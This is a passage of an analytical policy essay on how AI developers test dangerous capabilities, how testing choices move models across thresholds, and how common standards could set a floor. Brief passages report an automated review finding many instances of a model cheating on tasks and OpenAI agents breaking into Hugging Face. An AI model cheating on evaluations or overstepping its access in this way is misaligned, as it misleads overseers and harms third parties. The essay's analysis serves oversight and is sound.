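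The estimates of the speed-up also vary a great deal with the method:

| Estimate | Speed-up over earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| METR, from one of Anthropic's private indicators | 1.97 |
| METR, main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same data with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
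| METR staff, overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The two system card figures come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. The other figures come from Brinsa's account of METR's work.

According to METR, most of the assumptions behind the range from 1.1 to 2.9 fit the data about equally well, and the threshold of 2 is near the middle of that range. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, included a relatively slow period for Anthropic, which makes later progress look faster. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, which would give a lower ratio. A company that chooses its own baseline, models and assumptions could therefore get a result on either side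 of the threshold without misreporting anything.

### Ratings that cost the developer

If developers always steered their models below thresholds, several of their decisions since 2025 would be hard to explain.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the system High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies took on filters, monitoring and security work that they could have avoided by interpreting the results more generously. Still, these precautions were much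 less of a burden than a long delay would have been, and both companies released their products.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company then gave a worse assessment of its own biological and chemical risk than it had in February. Mowshowitz had expected some mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal all of them. A developer intent on looking safe would have had good reason not to disclose the lapse.

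OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is stronger evidence of good faith, because the safeguards cost much more. The company could have argued for a lower rating by stopping the browser test after a day or by pointing to Irregular's results. The timing weakens this evidence somewhat, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the company's first warning, which would have made a low hacking rating hard to defend.

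Anthropic changed its position on AI research over about three months. After saying "not yet" in August, it told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company announced it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

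Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence, so this decision counts in its favor. But outside pressure may explain part of the change. METR had published its findings five days earlier. The day after they came out, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The announcement also appeared in a securities filing, and investors can sue a company that hides a known risk in such a filing.

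METR has also found cases where a developer's evidence held up. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). An automated review of the model's reasoning found it unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, though it also found many instances of cheating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic report from the one with the staff survey, described the evidence as "generally clearly represented". Both companies had agreed to METR's review, so these cases are weak evidence about developers that don't allow outside review.

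### Haste, cost and immature methods

Careful testing is slow compared with the pace at which developers work. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Anthropic's August report covered models only up to July 15, and Mowshowitz remarked that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If AI keeps speeding up research, developers will have even less time to test each model before the next one is ready.

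Cost is a better excuse for a weak task set than for a short test run. AISI's hacking tests showed that running a model longer is cheap, so a wealthy company can hardly blame cost for a low token cap. Good tasks are much harder to produce. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and studies that follow real novices through laboratory work need months and many participants.

The methods are also immature. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score badly on risk analysis partly because the practices it requires are still being developed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected the acceleration it found, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up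 of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR gains nothing from a low rating, so its surprise suggests that a developer could also have underestimated the speed-up in good faith.

Both carelessness and manipulation would tend to produce a long run of scores that are too low, so such a run does not establish bad faith. A missing tool, a bad prompt or a short time limit can only lower a score, and these are the mistakes a rushed team makes. Memorized answers and cheating raise scores, but careful testers look for those.

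### What outsiders can tell about intent

Showing intent would require a company's internal records, such as evidence that staff ran a test several ways and published the lowest score, or moved a pass mark after seeing a result. Published reports contain only the method the company settled on. Anthropic's change from ten planned attempts per task to one lowered its scores, but it also made testing simpler and cheaper, and no public evidence establishes which of these was the reason for the change.

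The August report comes closest, because it shows that Anthropic had doubts it did not share with the public. It does not show why. The company may have wanted to avoid the threshold, or it may have thought its central estimate was the fairest summary of uncertain evidence. After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

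Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that disclose the most, so a lack of evidence against other companies doesn't show that they test better. Anthropic appears often in these examples partly because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR examine them. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not share the results, so outsiders could not check them for flaws.

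Mowshowitz's description fits the record better than systematic cheating does. He expects a leading company to change or ignore its threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have made good release decisions so far. He still wants companies to honor their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because people rushing toward a release will find reasons to make an exception.

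The case for a floor holds whether or not developers choose methods to keep their models below thresholds. Suppose one tester sets a low token cap on a hacking test because of a deadline, and another sets the same cap because a low score is convenient. Both would report the same misleadingly low success rate, and both companies might release the model without safeguards it needs. A rule requiring a higher cap would correct both results. A regulator could enforce it by checking the cap, which is much easier than proving a motive.

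A developer's intent affects how closely someone has to check its tests. An honest developer will mostly follow the purpose of a rule, while a dishonest one will follow its letter and use the choices it leaves open to get favorable results. Common standards meant to prevent careless testing could rely largely on the developer's own records, but preventing deliberate gaming would require someone outside the company to inspect the tests.

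## Why would a common standard set a floor, and when would it fail to?

The argument for a common standard starts from competition between developers. It has five steps:

1. A result above a capability threshold costs the developer money, time and customers.
2. The choice of test method can put a model on either side of the threshold, and the developer makes that choice.
3. A developer that tests thoroughly pays these costs, while a rival that tests lightly avoids them and can take its customers.
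4. Each developer therefore does better by testing lightly, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested thoroughly.
5. A standard that binds every developer removes the light option, so everyone tests at least as thoroughly as the standard requires.

The restrictions that came with Astra's Critical rating support the first step, and the wide spread of scores under different methods supports the second. The best evidence for the third and fourth is that developers describe their own position this way. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic was writing about safeguards, but test results determine which safeguards a model needs, so the same pressure applies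 to the tests.

The fifth step is the weakest, because a rule alone does not stop developers from testing lightly. A simple game-theoretic model helps work out how much enforcement would be needed to stop them.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test thoroughly or lightly. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B tests thoroughly | B tests lightly |
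|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
| A tests lightly | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 1 by doing the same and 4 by testing lightly. If B tests lightly, A gets −3 by testing thoroughly and 0 by testing lightly. Light testing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore test lightly and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tested thoroughly, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

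The table reduces to a short formula. Count thorough testing as an effort of 1 and light testing as an effort of 0. Then:

A's payoff = 4 × B's effort − 3 × A's effort

Thorough testing lowers a developer's own payoff by 3, through safeguards, delay and lost sales. It raises the other developer's payoff by 4, because that developer picks up some of those sales and faces a smaller risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. A binding standard makes both developers test thoroughly, which leaves only the top left cell of the table. Each then loses 3 from its own testing and gains 4 from the other's, for a payoff of 1.

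The game assumes that developers would rather have everyone test thoroughly, and several of their leaders say so. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposes an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would write common assessment protocols that the most advanced models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Companies that would fall behind if they alone were careful would ask for rules like these. So would large companies that expect rules to burden their smaller challengers, although both Hassabis and Anthropic want to spare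 smaller developers.

Developers might also escape the dilemma without a standard, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose each one tests thoroughly until it catches the other testing lightly, and then tests lightly forever. A cheater gets 4 once and 0 afterwards. An honest developer gets 1 every round, which adds up to 1/(1 − d) if each round counts d times as much as the one before. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if this sum is at least 4, so d must be at least 0.75. Patient developers could therefore keep each other honest, but only if each can see how the other tests, which is rarely possible from outside. A company that expects the race to end within a few years also has less reason to care about later rounds.

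Reputation might also lead developers to test thoroughly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest. In the game, a reputational bonus would have to be worth more than 3 to make thorough testing the better choice. Job candidates can see whether a company publishes risk reports, but they are unlikely to know its token cap on hacking tests, so reputation probably improves test methods less than it improves more visible practices. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

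### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have responded to the dilemma by making their promises conditional. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's version has changed direction. In 2025 the company promised certain safeguards and said it might lower them if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. The policy in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it will do only in certain competitive situations:

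| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protections, and to delay until it does |
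| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it is past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company announced in November that it had met this threshold, so the first two promises may soon matter.

None of these situations covers a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic's unconditional plans would still apply in that case, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it went ahead largely because other companies' models posed the same risks anyway, it would have to explain the comparison in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report.

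In the game, the second promise amounts to "I will test thoroughly if you do". If both developers followed that rule and could observe each other, light testing would earn 0 instead of 4, and thorough testing would be the better choice. But Anthropic is bound only if it has "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. A common standard with outside checks would supply some of that evidence and make promises like this one more effective.

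OpenAI sets strict requirements but allows an exception when a rival is less careful. Under the April 2025 wording of its framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed. That wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. By contrast, Google DeepMind in September 2025 removed a sentence saying that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept a narrower clause about security.

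Conditional clauses seem reasonable, since a safeguard does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but Williams and colleagues give several reasons to worry about them. A company can overestimate a rival's model, especially when it relies on the rival's own publicity, or fail to notice safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Two slightly different models can be more dangerous together than either is alone. A single careless company could cause several others to lower their protections at once, or each could make small reductions that nobody notices until they add up. Stelling and colleagues also warn of collective weakening.

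Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic's change for a different reason, objecting that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and cited competition as the reason. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the change, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake. Both positions fit the game. A promise to test thoroughly regardless of what rivals do is hard to keep, and it does not bind a company that can withdraw it when competition gets harder. With a floor, companies would still adjust to each other, but there would be a limit to how far they could lower their testing standards.

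### What happens when a developer can evade the standard

Suppose a standard exists, but a developer can test lightly and appear to comply. Doing so costs the developer e, which covers the work of disguising the light test and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose evading the standard lowers a developer's payoff by e. If its rival complies, the developer gets 4 − e by evading and 1 by complying. If its rival evades, it gets −e by evading and −3 by complying. In both cases, the developer does better by evading if e is less than 3. The floor therefore holds only if e is greater than 3, which is also the amount by which thorough testing lowers a developer's payoff.

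If evasion costs 2, both developers evade and each ends up with −2, which is worse than the 0 they would have had with no standard. The public would also be worse off in one respect, because it would believe that both models had passed a thorough test.

The break-even point is the same in both cases only because of the payoffs in the table. Suppose a thorough tester facing a light one gets −5 instead of −3, and evasion lowers a developer's payoff by 4. A developer will then comply if it expects its rival to comply, since 1 is better than 0, and evade if it expects its rival to evade, since −4 is better than −5. Because the outcome depends on what each expects of the other, an inspector who published the results of honest checks could do a lot of good just by reassuring both.

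Penalties have to be larger when inspectors miss some evaders. If the only cost of evasion is a fine, and inspectors catch one evader in four, the fine has to exceed 12 to make the expected cost greater than 3. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework looks far too small by this measure. Lawsuits, lost contracts and embarrassment would also raise e, perhaps by much more than the fine does.

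A less demanding standard needs less enforcement. In the formula, a standard that requires half of a thorough test costs each developer 1.5 and leaves each with 0.5 if both comply, so it holds if evasion costs more than 1.5. An evasion cost of 2 is enough to sustain this standard but not the full one. A regulator with few inspectors may therefore get better testing from a modest rule than from an ambitious one. This assumes that both rules cost the same to evade, which may be wrong. A precise but demanding requirement, such as a high token budget that appears in the logs, could be easier to check than a vague and lenient one.

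### What the standard has to get right

The game suggests four conditions for a real floor.

To set a floor, a common standard must govern the testing choice that decides the result. Astra scored anywhere from 0% to 91% in Irregular's tests, depending on the tasks. A standard that set a generous token budget but left the tasks to the developer would be very easy to evade, because the developer could comply and still choose tasks the model fails.

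Anthropic's first policy, for example, fixed the amount of computing power for elicitation at 1%, but the techniques used also mattered. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

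The standard must also be at least as demanding as what careful testers already do. A lower minimum still helps if some developers test even less, but it doesn't affect those who already exceed it. Careful practice also changes quickly. Until late 2025, capping hacking tests at a few million tokens barely lowered the results, but by the following July the same cap cut the best models' measured time horizon about sevenfold, so a standard copied from good practice in 2025 would have been weak within a year.

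To set a floor, a common standard must cover every serious competitor. If it covers A but not B, A gets −3 and B gets 4, so A would be better off with no standard. Hassabis's proposal would cover frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights, but it has two gaps. First, it defines a frontier model by a set of benchmarks that the standards body would update as AI improves, so a company a year behind might be exempt even though its model was as dangerous as last year's leading models. Second, a pass would be required only for deployment in the American market, so a company could use a dangerous model for its own research without one.

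Finally, someone must check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require evaluation by CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, before a model's release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out the evaluations. An understaffed center would let models through by missing deadlines, and developers would have little reason to make its work easy. The institute thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

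These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A standard that covers every choice and keeps up with the best practice is more expensive to comply with, so evasion has to cost more. It also takes more inspectors to check. The strictest standard that satisfies the first two conditions may therefore fail the fourth.

### The minimum may become the norm

A floor can lead companies that now go beyond it to test less. OpenAI let Astra work on a browser for 29 hours before the model produced its first attack. If a standard required only 24 hours, some companies would stop there, because staff who wanted to continue would have to justify the extra spending and the risk of a worse rating.

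The people who set the minimum may set it too low. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to establish "consensus safeguards" now and strengthen them as AI improves. Consensus is quick, but it tends to settle near what the least willing participant will accept. The standards body Hassabis proposes would get most of its money from industry and would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies taking them. He wants it to build the capacity to write its own secret tests later.

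This objection doesn't apply in the game, where both developers already test lightly and a weak standard can only improve matters. It matters in practice because some real developers test more than the game predicts. Suppose A makes a full effort and B makes none, and a standard then requires an effort of 0.4. If A drops to the minimum and B rises to it, average effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

That trade is worthwhile if a disaster is most likely to come from the least tested model, because raising B from 0 to 0.4 then matters more than what A gives up. But if A has the strongest model, which is quite likely given how much careful testing costs, the loss could be larger than the gain. The loss also depends on why A was doing more. A company that tests hard because it fears lawsuits or wants to attract cautious customers would still have those reasons under a standard, but one that does so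 because nobody has told it how much is enough might well stop.

The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid a weak minimum, but not to abandon minimums altogether. It also counts against the modest standard that seemed advisable where enforcement is weak.

### Passing as a legal defense

After an attack, a developer that had passed the required tests could argue in court that it had done what the law asked. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may still reject. Legislators can make compliance a full defense.

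If passing the required tests were a full legal defense, developers would lose one of their main reasons to test beyond the minimum. The defense could even discourage extra testing, because a developer whose extra tests found a danger would have a document showing that it knew about the danger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" that leaves states free to go further. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Amodei's position is more credible because his company would benefit from a legal shield, but it is only a proposal, and legislators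 may bargain it away.

A clause ruling out the legal defense would deal with the courts, but people inside a company or a regulator can also let a pass replace their own judgment. Executives under pressure to release a model may treat a pass as settling whether it is safe, and so may customers. The 2025 reports already moved from scores to reassuring conclusions with little explanation, and a government-approved test would make that easier. A standard can reduce the problem by stating narrowly what a pass means, for instance that a model failed certain tasks within a certain budget. The developer would then still have to argue that the model was safe.

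### Prescribed tests may crowd out better ones

A required test uses some of testers' limited time. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for AI's dangers, so early legislation might have produced pointless compliance work. By November he was proposing a law with mandatory testing, which suggests he thinks the methods have matured enough.

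Anthropic had this problem with its own rules. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 one round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, and the company thought the delay had made the results better. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also replaced its fixed rules on elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort potential attackers would make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated when researchers discover new ones.

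This is evidence that a rigid rule can hinder good testing, but Anthropic was judging its own compliance and had reasons to prefer looser rules. The same review also found that elicitation techniques were missing, which a short list of required steps would probably have caught. The experience supports prescribing a few basic techniques more than prescribing a timetable.

How much useful work a standard crowds out depends on what it requires. Running a model longer is cheap and takes little staff time, but a required laboratory study with human novices could easily displace something more useful.

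Outdated tests are the harder part of this objection to answer. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every three months and replacing those that no longer distinguish between models. That is fast for a regulator, but a realistic hacking test can take longer to build. To keep to that schedule, a standards body would need several replacements in development at once and the staff to build them. Letting developers substitute a harder test of the same ability would also help, provided that someone outside the company agreed that it was harder.

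### Adding a duty to do more

A common reply to all three objections is to keep the floor but also require developers to go beyond it when necessary. Every developer would have to run the prescribed tests and show that they were enough for its own model.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out in some detail a duty for developers to justify the assumptions behind their safety conclusions, though without a common minimum standard. A developer would list these assumptions, including that it has considered all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test tasks could not carry out the real attack, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. The developer would defend each assumption, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

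The floor makes a duty to test thoroughly easier to enforce. In the game, the duty works without a floor only if the penalty for evading it is more than 3. If a standard already secures half of the effort, the duty has to secure only the other half, so the penalty needs to be only a little more than 1.5. If the duty fails, the developers still do the half that the standard requires.

In principle, the duty also answers the objections, because a developer could not treat a pass as the end of its obligations and could justify using a better test. In practice, its success depends almost entirely on the reviewers. An inspector can check a token cap by reading a log, but only an expert with good access can tell whether a developer has tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. The developer's arguments will usually be well written. Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions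 cannot yet be justified well, and that nobody knows how to show full elicitation for a model that might cause harm on its own. Strict reviewers would therefore halt much of the industry's work, while lenient ones would approve boilerplate.

A narrower duty might avoid that choice. One option is to make developers report the result of any test they run that is harder than the required one, but that would give them a reason not to run harder tests. A better option is to require every developer to match the strongest elicitation method that any of them has published. Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard is a weaker, voluntary version of the same idea.

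A matching rule would also change developers' incentive to publish stronger test methods. Today, a developer that reveals one may only make its own models look more dangerous. Under a matching rule, its rivals would have to use the method too. In the formula, when every developer adds one unit of effort, each loses 3 and gains 4, so each would benefit from raising the requirement for all. A developer has this incentive only if the rule binds its rivals, so a matching rule needs the same coverage and checking as the floor.

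## Which parts of a capability test can be fixed for everyone?

A common standard sets a floor only if it covers the choices that determine the result. Some of those choices are easy to standardize, but others are not, either because testing every model the same way would measure some models badly or because nobody yet knows what the rule should be.

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union reached the broadest agreement so far in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The document builds on AI 800-2, draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, released in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary.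 The Network's document and the NIST draft are both voluntary, and both deal with automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

### Scoring

The network distinguishes between judging a model's answers and getting them. It thinks the scoring criteria, graders and rubric (a written grading scheme) used for judging "should always be comparable". Its advice on the prompts and settings used to get the answers depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester comparing how one prompt works on several models should hold everything else constant, while one who wants to know what a model is capable of should give it the conditions in which it does best.

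Scoring is easy to standardize when a computer can check the answer, as in "capture the flag" hacking puzzles. Many biology questions can't be checked this way, so testers often use an AI model as the grader. A standard would then have to specify the model and version, its instructions and the rubric, and require testers to compare a sample of its grades with human ones, as the network recommends. Scores would still vary slightly between runs, because models can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to remove randomness. A standards body would also need a grader that its developer could not withdraw, which favors a model with downloadable weights.

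A standard can also specify how to combine repeated attempts into one score. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt scores about 67% if one success in five attempts is enough, but about 6% if it needs at least three. A one-line rule would take that choice away from developers, although the right rule depends on the attacker.

Statistical methods are similarly easy to prescribe. NIST's report AI 800-3 presents a method that often gives a more precise margin of error than current techniques. NIST demonstrated it on 22 leading models and three common tests. A standard could improve testers' incentives by letting a developer rule out a danger only if the top of the score's margin of error is below the threshold. A small task set would then make clearance harder to get. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 40%. On 24 tasks, the 95% range reaches about 60%, so the developer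 could not rule out the danger. On 200 tasks, it reaches about 47%, so the developer could. This rule does not address weak elicitation, which lowers the score itself and leaves the margin of error about the same.

### One prompt for all models or one for each

Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks with the prompts and tools that suit them best. A standard prescribes one prompt and one set of tools, which happen to suit model A, so A scores 58% and B scores 35%. If the threshold is 50%, only A exceeds it, although the two models are equally capable. The error will tend to be largest for models least like those the standard was designed for, including models that did not exist when it was written.

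The same setting can also mean different things for different models. Many models have a "reasoning effort" setting, but each company decides what "high" means. Tokens are not a common unit either, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

If the standard instead lets each developer tailor the elicitation to its own model, B can show its full ability, but only if B's developer tries hard to find it. The developer chooses how many prompts to try, which tools to build and when to stop, and it benefits from stopping early. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify whether a tester has drawn out a model's full abilities.

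Using the same protocol for every model understates what some models can do, but tailoring it to each model gives developers back the discretion that the standard was supposed to remove. For dangerous capabilities, understatement is a serious enough problem that strict uniformity is a bad choice. The assessment is meant to estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker will use whatever prompt works.

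Independent evaluators, who don't gain from a low score, also tailor their methods. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses the scaffolding for each model from several options and adjusts it to fix spurious failures, even though the measurements are meant to put all models on one scale.

AISI's experience suggests that standards can cover only part of elicitation. Its staff spent two months standardizing elicitation experiments across teams working on different dangers, and wrote a checklist. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. The checklist covers the scientific side in detail. It requires researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep training data apart from test data, report failed attempts as well as successful ones, fix obvious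 faults and exhaust the known prompting techniques. AISI treats the more creative parts as "evolving norms" and has a working group to coordinate them. If an institute with no model to sell can't reduce these parts to rules for its own staff, a regulator is unlikely to do so for rival companies.

### Requiring effort without prescribing a prompt

A standard can avoid much of the dilemma by fixing how hard testers must try and leaving them free to choose how.

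The simplest rule would set a minimum token budget and a minimum number of attempts, since changing either can move a model across a threshold. A fixed number soon becomes outdated, so a rule could instead require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. METR does something similar when it checks, after each round of tests, whether the model had enough tokens. On hacking tests, though, the strongest models may still be improving at any budget a tester can afford, so the rule would also need a spending limit. A limit in dollars would partly adjust over time, since the same money buys more computation as prices fall.

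METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take about a day, but in practice breakdowns and faulty tasks stretch this to at least one or two weeks. A standard that required ten attempts per task would therefore take longer to meet than the theoretical run time, mostly because of repairs.

A standard could require developers to test a version of the model that almost never refuses. The network asks only that testers document whether safeguards were on and justify the choice. The stricter rule is easy for a developer to follow, but an outside evaluator can follow it only if the developer supplies such a version.

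*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, offers a partial solution for evaluators who have only the public model. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the average severity of the answers:

expected harm = (1 − refusal rate) × severity when the model complies

Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its answers to the rest average 80 points of severity. Another refuses nothing and averages 4 points. Both have an expected harm of 4, but anyone who gets past the first model's safeguards receives answers twenty times as severe. *FUSE* therefore reports the refusal rate and the severity separately. The severity score still covers only the requests the model answered, which may be the milder ones.

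A rule could require developers to train the model on the dangerous skill before testing it. Some developers already say they might do this. One framework lists such training as an option alongside better prompts and tools. Stelling and colleagues scored that framework relatively well on elicitation but wanted it to specify how much computing power the training would use. A standard could set that amount and supply the practice problems.

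Training a model on practice problems before the test is harder to standardize than a token budget. The same problems may help one model more than another, just as a common prompt may. An outside evaluator usually can't do the training without access to the model's weights. Training a leading model to be better at making weapons also creates an attractive target for theft, so a careful regulator might require this training only for tests of hacking and AI research.

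**Separate sets of tasks.** Testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they report will overstate what the model can do, because the prompts end up fitting those particular tasks. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things out by hand
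- a tuning set of 70 to 80% of the tasks, for improving the prompts and settings
- a final set of 20 to 30%, which testers do not look at until they produce the reported score

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and testers with a large collection can tune on a smaller share. METR reverses the suggested split, tuning on a small set and testing on a larger one.

The split makes scores less precise. A final set of 20 to 30% of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks would contain only 14 to 21 tasks, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of more than 20 points in either direction. Developers would need much larger collections of tasks or would have to tune on tasks from elsewhere.

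The separation mainly prevents scores that are too high, while a developer hoping to avoid safeguards would err toward scores that are too low. However, the network also wants testers to record each change they tried and its effect, and those records could reveal a tester who stopped while the score was still rising. A standard could require testers to continue until, say, five changes in a row have each added less than one point.

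The network also considers it best practice to document and approve the experiments and a draft report before testers get access to the model. If the draft had to include the pass criterion, a developer could not choose one after seeing the scores.

**A common attacker.** How much effort a test should involve depends on which attacker the tester has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that when tests assume different attackers, their results can't be compared, and that this may not be visible. It proposes building each test around a defined attacker. For example, a standard might specify two experienced hackers with $50,000 and three months. That description would determine the budget, attempts, tools and training, but testers could still choose the prompts that suit their model.

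In a description like this, money and time are easy to specify but skill is hard. The same work cites biology research from RAND, a policy research organization, in which small differences in participants' expertise and resources had large and unexpected effects on performance. Two developers could both claim to have simulated "a graduate student in biology" and have very different skill levels in mind.

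Where a standard can't prescribe the test method, it can require developers to describe the one they used. At minimum, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a list of the elicitation methods used in each test, so that outsiders can compare them with good practice and with what a real attacker would do. Listing methods takes little effort and doesn't put any model at a disadvantage. But a list may not show how much work went into each method, since "prompt optimization" could describe an afternoon's work or a month's.

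### Choosing the tasks

Tasks influence a test's result more than anything else in it, and in principle a standard can prescribe them exactly by giving every model the same problems. NIST began such a program, AITE, in July 2026. It uses common data, metrics and scoring for all participating models, and developers can't see the data in advance. Published results will include a measure of uncertainty for each model (NIST, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program is voluntary and starts with models that handle images and text. AITE therefore does not yet test for dangerous capabilities.

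Hiding the tasks keeps models from memorizing them, but it also keeps outside experts from checking their quality. In ISED's post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about methods but accepts that testers should withhold sensitive biological and hacking tasks. A standards body could show the tasks to a few vetted reviewers instead of publishing them, though most people with the right expertise in hacking AI models work or have worked for the companies whose models are being tested.

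NIST is also working on the opposite approach, in which each organization designs an assessment for its own needs. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for doing this. That makes sense for hospitals or banks choosing an AI system, since their needs differ. It would be a poor model for a safety floor, which is meant to stop developers from choosing test methods that favor them.

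### What the international guidance leaves out

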